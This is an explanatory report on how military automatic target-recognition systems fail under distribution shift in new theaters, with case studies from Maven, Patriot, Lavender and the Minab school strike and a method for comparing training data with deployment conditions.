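# Moving target-recognition systems to new wars: how changed conditions cause wrongful targeting

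## How target recognition learns and what changes when the war changes

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and classifies possible military targets in data from cameras, infrared sensors or radar. Armed forces want it because drones, aircraft and satellites collect far more imagery than people can look through. *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues, 2016) traces the term to the early 1980s and to LANTIRN, an American program for flying and aiming at night.

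Most current systems learn to recognize targets from example images. Those images come from particular places, seasons, sensors and vehicles, and few of these may be the same in the next war. A theater is the region where a war or campaign takes place, including its terrain, climate, people and equipment. Moving a system to a new theater nearly always causes distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. The software can then label a bus or an ally's vehicle as enemy armor, with a high confidence score and no warning.

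### From sensor to score

An ATR system detects the spots in an image where a target might be and classifies each one, in a category as broad as "vehicle" or as narrow as one model of tank. Much of the research concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed image from the echoes a moving radar collects along its path, and works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic design, which Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts proposed in 1993. A fast prescreening pass discards obvious background, a discrimination stage removes natural clutter that resembles a target, and a classifier categorizes what remains. If the prescreening pass discards a target, even a good classifier cannot recover it. Many newer camera systems use a single neural network for the whole process, but they can still fail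 at either detection or classification.

The classifier scores each category, and the user usually sees the highest score as a confidence score between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports an object. A lower threshold misses fewer real targets but reports more harmless objects as targets.

A score of 0.9 may not mean that an object has a 90 percent chance of being a target. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross define accurate scores in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, a test kit that the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2003. Scores are accurate if, among all the objects that the software reports with a given probability of being a target, about that fraction are targets. Developers can check this only on the data they have.

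Comparing a system's reports with the truth gives four counts: true positives (TP, targets the system flags), false negatives (FN, targets it misses), false positives (FP, non-targets it flags) and true negatives (TN, non-targets it leaves alone). Three measures are based on these counts.

Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real targets that the system flags.

False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of non-targets that the system wrongly flags.

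Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged objects that really are targets.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This score weights the two equally, which is more appropriate for benchmarks than for combat. Radar engineers sometimes count false alarms per square kilometer, so false-alarm rates from different papers may not be comparable.

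### What a model takes from its training images

Srinivas (2013), in *Discriminative Models for Robust Image Classification*, describes the usual setting, in which the developer has a collection of labeled images and wants a rule that will put a new image into the right category. To train a neural network, a program runs the images through the model, compares each output with the label, adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

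That procedure doesn't specify which part of the image is the tank. If all the tanks in the collection stood on sand and all the trucks stood on asphalt, the sand would predict the label as well as the turret does, and training would reinforce reliance on either. A model can also learn to use signs of the season, such as leaf cover or the infrared contrast between a warm engine and cold ground, or features specific to a viewing angle. Zhou and colleagues note that in radar, even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. They also note that a model may rely on correlations that work within one dataset but are not stable elsewhere.

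MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s, is still the field's most familiar benchmark. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* reports that some methods classified its images well even with the targets hidden, so something other than the vehicle must have carried clues to the label. An ordinary test would not have exposed the problem, because developers usually test on images set aside from the same collection, which contain the same clues.

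### Four ways the data can change

To distinguish the cases, let x be an image and y the true category of the object in it. Then p(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs, p(y) gives the share of objects in each category, and p(y|x) is the probability that an object with a given appearance belongs to category y.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given an input, stays the same. This happens if developers train a model on summer images and an army uses it in January. A tank under snow is still a tank, so the correct label for each image is unchanged. A perfect classifier would still work as well, but a real one approximates p(y|x) only for the kinds of images it was trained on, and this one had no examples with snow.

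Base-rate shift is a change in p(y), the mix of military and civilian objects, while the appearance of each kind stays the same. It can make most of a system's flags wrong even if its recall and false-alarm rate don't change. Suppose a system has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. On a front where 4,000 of 10,000 vehicles are military, it flags 3,600 of those and 300 civilian ones, a precision of 92 percent. On the roads around a city, where 100 of 10,000 vehicles are military, it flags 90 of those and 495 civilian ones. Precision falls to 15 percent, so more than five of every six flagged vehicles are civilian. Wise and colleagues included a "target-rich" and a "target-poor" test mission in AdaptSAPS to vary the base rate, but even in the target-poor mission 30 percent of the images show targets, a far higher share than on a road through a populated area.

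A base-rate shift also changes p(y|x), since Bayes' rule makes it proportional to p(x|y) × p(y). But anyone who knows the new base rates can correct for this with simple arithmetic.

No such correction exists for concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes because the same appearance has come to mean something else. When American forces invaded Iraq in 2003, a T-72 tank in front of them was Iraqi. In Ukraine since 2022, both armies have fielded T-72s. A model that had learned to label every T-72 as an enemy would mislabel friendly ones there, even if nothing about the images had changed. If the model outputs only the vehicle type, its answer is still right, and the error is in the rule or habit of treating every T-72 as a target. Testing the model alone would not find that error.

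The remaining case is the unknown class, a kind of object that was absent from the training data, so its p(y) was zero in training and is above zero now. Combine harvesters in a farming region are an unknown class for a model trained on desert imagery. AdaptSAPS simulates this by training on 72 images of a single T-72 and 72 of easy background, then adding trucks and a bulldozer to the harder missions as "confusers", objects that resemble targets but are not targets.

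In real deployments, several conditions change at once. An army that takes a system from a desert campaign to a European winter gets new backgrounds, denser civilian traffic, unfamiliar vehicles and different allies, and it cannot tell from a drop in accuracy alone which change caused it.

### How a classifier can be confident and wrong

Many classifiers have a fixed list of categories and convert their raw scores, z, into probabilities with a formula known as softmax:

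p(category i) = exp(z_i) / sum of exp(z_j) over all categories j

The probabilities always add up to 1, so softmax has to divide them among the categories on the list, even if the object is none of them. Suppose the list is tank, personnel carrier and truck. A clear image of a tank might give raw scores of 6, 1 and 2, which softmax turns into a 98 percent probability of "tank". A combine harvester matches nothing on the list well and might score 1, −4 and −3, but softmax again returns 98 percent for "tank". Softmax uses only the differences between the scores, which are the same in both cases, so the result doesn't reflect how weak the match was, which was the only sign that the object was unfamiliar.

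Real networks can behave worse than this toy example. Training does little to constrain the output for images unlike the training set, so the raw scores for those images may be high as well. El-Darymli and colleagues point out that even a known target's radar signature can come to resemble that of a different class when conditions change.

A silent failure is a wrong output given with high confidence and no warning. Raising the confidence threshold does not help, because the harvester passes any threshold that the tank passes. Adding a "none of these" category helps somewhat, but the examples that define it also come from the old theater. Researchers have developed separate methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, called out-of-distribution detection, but a plain classifier does not include them.

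### What an error leads to

How much harm a wrong label does depends on who acts on it, or what.

In its mildest use, ATR helps analysts by marking objects in imagery for a person to interpret. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, worked this way. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) describes how it detected vehicles and equipment in drone video, so that analysts supervised the software instead of scanning everything by hand. A false alarm here may waste a few minutes of an analyst's time. A miss can be serious because nobody may be checking the frames that the software left unmarked. A wrong label can also enter a database that someone later uses to plan a strike.

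Other systems nominate targets: they propose objects to strike, and a person approves or refuses each one. A false alarm then becomes a proposal to use force, and the person reviewing it may be the last check. That person can do little to catch errors if they have seconds to decide and see only the image the system used and its confidence score. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, observes that there is limited doctrine for handling confidence scores. Nomination also needs finer labels. Pierson argues that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from the T-90 that Russia developed from it.

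Some weapons select and engage targets themselves. No person reviews each label, so a false alarm above the threshold leads to an attack unless another limit prevents it, such as a boundary on the search area or a time limit. Failing to recognize a real target can also lead to harm, if the weapon flies past a tank and keeps searching over the next village.

One detector could serve in all three roles. An error rate that analysts can accept in drone video may be far too high for a munition, so putting a detector to a new use can require as much caution as moving it to a new place.

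### Wrongful targeting and the law

Wrongful targeting means force directed at people or objects that are not lawful targets, or at friendly forces. The term does not cover all civilian harm. Bystanders killed in a strike on a real ammunition depot fall under a separate rule, proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. The term also does not imply guilt, because a commander may take every feasible precaution and still hit a civilian bus. The definition includes friendly forces because the technical failure is the same, though the rules that protect civilians were not written for them.

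International humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war, places two duties on attackers that are directly relevant to ATR. The duty of distinction requires them to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at what is military. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The duty of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as is feasible, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. Both duties appear in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about the person's status.

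These duties bind people and states. A commander cannot meet the duty to verify by citing a score of 98 percent unless there is reason to think that such scores are reliable in this theater.

### Standard and extended operating conditions

Radar engineers met the problem of changed conditions long before neural networks took over their field. In the 1990s the Pentagon's research agency and the Air Force ran the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition program, which produced the MSTAR images. *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1995) describes the program's goals, which included recognizing vehicles when their moving parts were in different positions, when they were partly hidden and when they carried different equipment. The report sorted everything that shapes an image into three groups: what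 the software must determine, such as the vehicle type; what the operator already knows, such as the angle at which the radar looks down; and what nobody will try to determine, such as dents. A good feature for recognition would respond strongly to the vehicle type and hardly at all to the dents.

A year later, in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) named and listed the harder circumstances: changes in the radar's viewing angle, turned turrets and other moving parts, added or missing equipment, concealment, and differences between vehicles of the same type. They argued for software that uses a physical model to predict how a target would look under the conditions at hand. They warned that systems that match new images against measured examples work only in the situations those examples cover. Today's neural networks mostly learn from examples, so the warning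 applies to them.

Wissinger, Ristroph and colleagues (1999), in *MSTAR's extensible search engine and model-based inferencing toolkit*, were still aiming at "highly unconstrained imaging scenarios". Ross and Mossing (1999), in *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, drew on three years of independent evaluations to explain how to select test conditions. El-Darymli and colleagues define two terms that came out of this work. Operating conditions are "standard" when they are the same as in training or very close to it, and "extended" when they differ, so snow is a standard condition for a system trained in snow. They add that standard conditions will seldom last in any real deployment.

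In practice, the benchmark's test conditions stayed close to its training conditions. In the standard MSTAR test, a system trains on images from a radar looking down at 17 degrees and is tested on the same types of vehicle at 15 degrees. An extended test might use images taken at 30 degrees or add a new variant of a tank. The public images came from two sites, one near Huntsville, Alabama, and one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. When Wise and colleagues divided the images into test missions, they assumed that the difference between the two collections did not matter. The extended conditions of the 1990s therefore covered a turned turret much better than a change of country, and they did not cover which side a vehicle belonged to.

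## What happened when military systems met unfamiliar conditions

The standard MSTAR test changes the radar's viewing angle by two degrees. Conditions change far more in real deployments, and armed forces have published little about how their systems performed. The public record consists of a test that a general described in a talk, some accuracy figures that reached journalists, a set of friendly-fire inquiries from 2003, and conflicting accounts from reporters and officials of what the software did in two recent wars. Some of the best-known cases do not involve image recognition.

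### The Air Force missile test

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, testers first gave the program data from a sensor used to search for one surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. They then switched to a second sensor, used to search for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put the program's accuracy on the second set of data at "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence was about 90 percent.

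This is mainly covariate shift, because the images changed while the correct label stayed the same. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell from this result how much each one mattered. Simpson was right to find the program's confidence more worrying than its accuracy. If it had reported 25 percent confidence, an operator would have known to ignore it. An operator who believed its actual scores would have expected nine in ten answers to be correct, when only about one in four was.

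Simpson had no obvious reason to exaggerate a failure in his own service's program, but the evidence is thin: spoken remarks and a rounded number, with no published data. Because "accurate" is ambiguous, the 25 percent could be the share of missiles that the program found or the share of its detections that were right. Missing most missiles would make the program a poor tool, but a high rate of false detections could endanger civilians, such as farmers whose equipment was labeled as missiles.

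Simpson blamed the training data. According to the same article, such data is often lopsided because armed forces have plenty of imagery from the vantage points they normally use and very little from others. An air force can't go out and film more Russian or Chinese missiles the way a driverless-car company can film more pedestrians.

### Project Maven, from Somalia to Ukraine

Project Maven used recognition software in real operations, and most of what the public knows about its performance comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews the book and recounts the first deployment. The Pentagon approved the project in April 2017 and wanted algorithms in the field by the end of the year. The team met the deadline in Somalia, where special operators found the software useless and disconnected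 it. With a contractor's help, they later got some value from it. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

That is a precision below 50 percent. Distribution shift may have contributed, but so may haste. The models were at most a few months old, and the demonstration that got the project approved had used a startup's model trained on unclassified drone video. A weak model can have the same error rate as a good model used in unfamiliar conditions. Telling the two apart would require the models' accuracy on images like their training data, which the Pentagon hasn't released.

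Ukraine was a much bigger change. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, calls the Russian invasion the first opportunity to see how Maven worked in a conventional ground war between two armies. Earlier users in Somalia and Afghanistan had mostly looked for people and vehicles in drone video. In Ukraine, the software had to find tanks, often in satellite images, in a country with snowy winters. According to Bloomberg figures cited by York, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's accuracy was closer to 60 percent and fell to 30 percent in snow.

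Interviews in Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) provide some independent support for the effect of weather. Her team spoke with current and former members of the 18th Airborne Corps, the American unit that developed Maven for targeting. Soldiers said they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, but that it still worked and they improved it with the developers. Probasco gives no figures for either change.

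Snow is a clear example of covariate shift. The published figures are closest to recall, because they describe how often Maven recognized a tank that was really there. If it identified 30 of 100 tanks in snow, it either missed the other 70 or labeled them as something else. Neither mistake directly puts a civilian at risk. Wrongful targeting becomes more likely if snow also made the software label more tractors and buses as tanks, but the published figures don't cover that. They also don't show whether Maven's confidence fell along with its accuracy, or whether the soldiers' 84 percent figure included snowy images.

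These figures are old, and developers have had years to change the models, so a score from 2024 is a poor guide to what Maven can do in late 2026. Newer field figures don't appear to be public. Kraus describes the system's spread to every US armed service and, since 2025, to NATO, but the only error rate in his account is the one from Somalia.

The number of targets has also grown, which affects how many errors people can catch. Kraus reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass 70 possible targets to Ukraine on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Probasco writes that about 20 people in the corps' targeting cell matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq, and that army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. Shared equally among 20 people, that would leave 72 seconds for each decision. One officer in Manson's book described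 agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Reviewers may do well enough at that speed while the software is usually right, but they get no extra time when a change in the weather makes it less reliable.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Changed conditions can cause errors even in systems that don't use machine learning. The Patriot air defense batteries that the United States took to Iraq in 2003 classified radar tracks using rules written by engineers, based on features such as speed and flight path. On March 23, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. An American F-16 pilot later fired on a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting him, but nobody was hurt. On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

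The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, examined the system in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that Patriot had done its main job well, engaging nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight with confirmed success and the ninth with probable success. The trouble came from the other traffic in the sky. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. The board estimated that this created millions of occasions on which a Patriot might observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very small chance of failure on each could lead to a shootdown.

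The arithmetic is the same as for the civilian vehicles in the previous section. Suppose, for illustration, that there were two million such occasions and that the system mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million. It would wrongly engage two aircraft. If it also engaged nine real missiles, its precision would be 82 percent, despite a false-alarm rate of only 0.0001 percent. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same false-alarm rate would have meant a precision above 99 percent.

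Patriot's designers had planned for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, which is a shift in base rates. The board noted that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. That makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when hesitation can be fatal, but given the conditions in Iraq, the board wanted operators to have more control.

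The base rate was one of several causes. The board also criticized the radio system that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly, and the poor sharing of information among air defense units. A British military inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules for that category were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, and nobody had narrowed them to the threat Iraq posed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and the Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working.

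This is the best-documented case of the group. Two governments investigated it and published causes as well as outcomes, although the Defense Science Board released only a summary.

### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli system called Lavender sorts people instead of images, but as with any trained model, its results depend on how people defined the labels. Nearly all the public information about it comes from Yuval Abraham's article *"Lavender"* (2024), in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. The article relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the software used data such as phone records and social connections to score almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, they said, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

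A source who had worked with the data science team said that it used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defense workers, in the training data. If that is true, the model learned to associate a rescue worker's pattern of calls and contacts with being a militant. Collecting more data with the same labels would only have reinforced that association, and a test with those labels would have counted the resulting errors as correct.

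Bad labels have an effect close to concept shift, although they aren't strictly distribution shift because the mistake is there from the beginning. "Operative" meant one thing in training and had to mean something narrower when the output became a reason to kill. Abraham's sources also described ordinary concept shift. In wartime, people in Gaza lost their phones or handed them to relatives and friends, so a number that had belonged to a militant might now belong to somebody else.

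The officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent correct. A 10 percent error rate across 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked. Some of the officers said they then spent around 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law.

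The officers' accounts are detailed and consistent with each other, but they are anonymous, and nobody outside the Israeli military has been able to examine the training labels or repeat the accuracy check. No public evidence connects a particular death to a particular score. The claim about labels, which matters most here, rests mainly on a single source.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that staff had begun phoning parents to collect their children after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate among the countries in the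 conflict, and notes that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible. President Trump told reporters in the summer that he didn't think the United States had done it.

The school building was once part of the neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that it is less than 100 yards from the base and that a wall went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. A satellite image from December 1, 2025, which Amnesty International (2026) analyzed, shows people in front of the walled-off school and what seems to be fresh paint on its walls. The American target data still listed the site as military.

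The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the record. An official similarly told the Associated Press that the analyst's finding never reached the people who develop targets.

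Warnings also came closer to the event. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites CNN's sources, who said that the target-development platform carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". If so, the failure was not silent, because the platform showed a warning and people overrode it.

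#### The dispute over AI's part

Maven had a role in the campaign as a whole. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that the system, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven also had a role in this strike, according to Air Force Times. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had already declined to discuss that question with the reporters whose story appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

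Officials initially told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which looked to them like an ordinary human mistake in war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew the same conclusion from interviews with former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The base was a fixed site that had probably been on a target list for years, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that software might have prevented the strike, because comparing old and new satellite images would have revealed the new wall and entrance.

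Reports in October were less favorable to the software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the internal review. They said Maven had included the school site among its recommended targets for the first day, and some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a strongly partisan article, relays Bloomberg's description of the unpublished report, which blames flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI.

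These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The wrong entry was older than Maven's use in this war, the software apparently passed it on, and people accepted it. The accounts differ on how much the last two steps mattered. Defense One (2026) treats the strike as a sign that Maven moves targets along faster than people can validate them. However, staff working at the older, slower pace had repeatedly reviewed the same building without correcting its entry. But a planner who expects the software to catch outdated entries has less reason to check their dates, and around 1,000 suggested targets on the first day left little time to check.

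Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, EconoTimes reports. He is probably right, but a person can make the final decision on the basis of a bad recommendation. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms can flag old data and prompt a further check, so feeding them outdated records would be a failure in how people configured the AI system. On that view, "human error" and "AI error" can overlap. The evidence for the outdated record is strong because several news organizations have reported it from different sources, but the claim of overreliance on Maven comes from unnamed people describing a document that the public can't read. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* reflects this uncertainty by calling the targeting system "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated.

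#### An outdated record and a misread image

A recognition model produces a label from an image, while a target database returns one that somebody assigned earlier, however old it is. The label for the building at Minab was once correct, but nobody updated the record when the building's use changed. This resembles concept shift, because the correct label for the same coordinates had changed, but the strike could have happened without any software misreading an image.

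The two problems need largely different remedies. Retraining a model on Iranian imagery would not have corrected the entry, and a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs would not have helped because the input was not unfamiliar. Expiry dates on records, a link between the analyst's tool and the database, or a new check of the site could have helped, but none of these would stop a munition from misidentifying a combine harvester as a tank.

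The two failures can be linked, though. If developers use an old database to label their training images, a model will learn that a school with a playground is a barracks. Albergotti also suggests that a recognition model that compares images over time could catch outdated records. According to the military experts Albergotti interviewed, people normally review targets in the last day or two before a strike and can request such a comparison if something seems odd. It is unclear whether anyone did.

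#### The unpublished inquiry and the death toll

The Pentagon had not published its investigation as of October 23, 2026. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, and that it was nearly finished (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). Lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent (2026) said the investigating official had submitted a first version in April. Bloomberg reported on October 15 that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections.

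In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Crust News, the mission also judged that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it didn't consider the UN report credible.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. The lowest is the Minab prosecutor's final figure, which includes 120 pupils and an unborn child. Airwars, a London group that documents civilian casualties, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and told the Associated Press that the total lies between 157 and 168. The UN mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media adopted the figure of 168 early on. A July letter from US senators (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) used a reported figure of at least 175, which had circulated in the press since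 March. The counts based on names are the most reliable, and they agree closely.

### Tracing a death to a model

Investigators have not traced a confirmed civilian death in any of these cases to a recognition model misreading images under changed conditions, and no such case appears to be on the public record. The Patriot shootdowns killed military aircrew, and the software was not trained on data. Israel disputes the allegation that Lavender played a part in particular deaths. The civilian deaths at Minab are not in doubt, but the reported error was in a database.

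This offers little reassurance, because armed forces hold all the evidence an investigator would need. To trace a death to a model, the investigator would need the image the model received, its label and score, the software version, and some record of what the human reviewer saw. Showing that a shift was responsible would also require the training data. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. He also raises the possibility that some of Manson's sources gave her a curated view.

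Who the victims are also affects what becomes public. The Patriot inquiries were detailed partly because the dead were American and British aircrew, whose governments wanted to know why they had died and could obtain the records. Families in Minab have no such access. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and the Associated Press found that relatives feared punishment for speaking to foreign media. Political will also matters. An American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, in a strike that did not involve Maven, and the Pentagon took responsibility within a month.

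A misread image is also easier to overlook than a destroyed school. If a drone strikes a farm truck because a model labeled it a rocket launcher, the official record may list a destroyed rocket launcher, and nobody will know to investigate. Researchers therefore have to rely mostly on laboratory tests to measure losses of accuracy, because there they know what each image shows.

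## Comparing the training data with the new theater

Before anyone tests a system in a new theater, its developers and the army that wants it can compare, in writing, what the training data contains with what the system will encounter there. They need only records of the training data and some knowledge of the place. The comparison can't produce an accuracy figure, but it shows where the system is most likely to fail and which tests are worth running.

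*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects in the field is complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data its developers used to build and test it. A camera in a snowy forest may deliver complete and accurate images that look nothing like the desert images used to train the system.

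### Condition by condition

The table below compares conditions for an invented case. An army has a detector trained on drone video of a desert war and wants to use it in northern Europe in winter.

| Condition | In the training data | In the new theater | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Sand and bare rock | Forest, fields, towns | Misses vehicles under trees |
| Season and weather | Dry summer | Snow, mud, fog | Misses snow-covered tanks |
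| Light | Mostly midday | Long nights, low sun | Takes a shadow for part of a vehicle |
| Sensor | Daylight camera | Daylight and infrared | Labels a warm delivery truck as armor |
| Height and angle | High, looking straight down | Low, looking sideways | Fails to recognize a tank from the side |
| Enemy equipment | T-72s, armed pickups | T-72s, T-90s | Misses T-90s |
| Allied equipment | Western tanks only | Western tanks and T-72s | Flags allied T-72s |
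| Civilian vehicles and buildings | Cars, flat-roofed houses | Timber trucks, snowplows, barns | Flags a timber truck as a rocket launcher |
| Dress and carried objects | Robes; few armed civilians | Winter camouflage jackets; hunters with rifles | Flags hunters as soldiers |
| Protected objects | None labeled | Ambulances, aid convoys | Flags an aid convoy as a military one |
| Share of vehicles that are military | About half | About 1 in 50 | Most flags are wrong |

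Each entry should include numbers, because "Snow: yes" could mean 50,000 frames from three winters or 40 frames from one afternoon, and those 40 probably show the same few vehicles under the same sky. Developers should also check combinations of conditions, since a dataset may include plenty of snow and plenty of infrared video but no infrared video of snow. Ten conditions with three possible values each make 59,049 combinations, so no dataset will include them all. Developers have to prioritize the combinations that will be common in the new theater and those in which an error would do the most harm.

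Large differences in camera height and angle are easy to overlook when two sets of images come from the same country in the same week. Deng (2023), in *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, also for UNIDIR, points out that a drone flying high collects images only from steep angles, and these images may be largely irrelevant to a drone flying low.

Filling in the row on dress and carried objects takes local knowledge. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper by two UNIDIR researchers published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives the example of a program that learns to classify people as combatants because they carry weapons. That may work in one region and fail in another where civilians customarily carry weapons. More images from the second region would not solve this on their own, because someone still has to tell the labelers what carrying a rifle indicates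 there.

The rows on allies, civilians and protected objects deserve at least as much attention as the rows that lead to misses, which an army looking for tanks will naturally worry about most.

Entries for the new theater also go out of date. *Benchmark II*, a UNIDIR report on a 2025 conference (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), lists terrain that the fighting has changed among the conditions military AI has to cope with. A town that was intact when someone filled in the table may be rubble a month later.

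No list of differences between the training data and the new theater will be complete. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 presentation in which an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated an algorithm for telling military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the algorithm marked a person walking in a parking lot and a tree as identical targets. Few people would have thought to list trees that resemble people. Holland Michel calls such failures "known unknowns" because we can expect some of them to happen but can't predict which. Finding no gaps is therefore only a weak reason for confidence, even though finding large ones is a strong reason for caution.

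### Records of the training data

Whoever fills in the column on training data needs to know when, where and with what sensor each batch of images was taken. Civilian machine learning usually records such information in a datasheet, a format that Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021 and modeled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a datasheet as covering why the dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected, processed and labeled it, which uses it does and doesn't suit, and how they distribute and maintain it.

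A datasheet for target recognition would need more detail about collection than most. It should list the dates, places, times of day, sensor models, heights and angles, with the number of images for each. It should also give the definitions that the labelers used. According to Abraham's source, the trouble with Lavender's training data began with a loose definition of "operative". Counting images by season or sensor would not have revealed that problem.

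Good records are rare even outside the military. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites studies that found this kind of documentation often inconsistent or incomplete, with little incentive for organizations to improve it. Deng cites a 2020 survey in which only 13 percent of active-duty US personnel said their agency had the systems to label data effectively, and 65 percent said troops spent more time looking for the right data than using it. *Bytes and Battles* adds that the relevant data may belong to several services, allies and contractors, who process it to different standards, and that some armed forces have struggled to digitize records of past operations. Secrecy probably makes this worse, because the date and place of a mission are among the details an army most wants to hide from an outside developer.

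Afina and Mannsperger report a Dutch defense ministry estimate that data governance takes about 80 percent of the effort of making an AI system work. The estimate is only a rule of thumb, but an army that buys a finished model without its records skips much of that work.

If a record is missing, the entry should be "unknown", and whoever decides on deployment should treat it as "absent". Developers can fill some of the gaps later. They can sample a few hundred frames to see whether the collection includes much snow, and the image files may still contain their dates. But they can't tell from the images alone how a labeler distinguished a fighter from a farmer years earlier.

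### Allies with the enemy's vehicles

A vehicle type listed in both the enemy and allied equipment rows is a case of concept shift. NATO's eastern members still operate many Soviet-designed vehicles, including T-72 tanks, BMP infantry fighting vehicles and BTR wheeled troop carriers.

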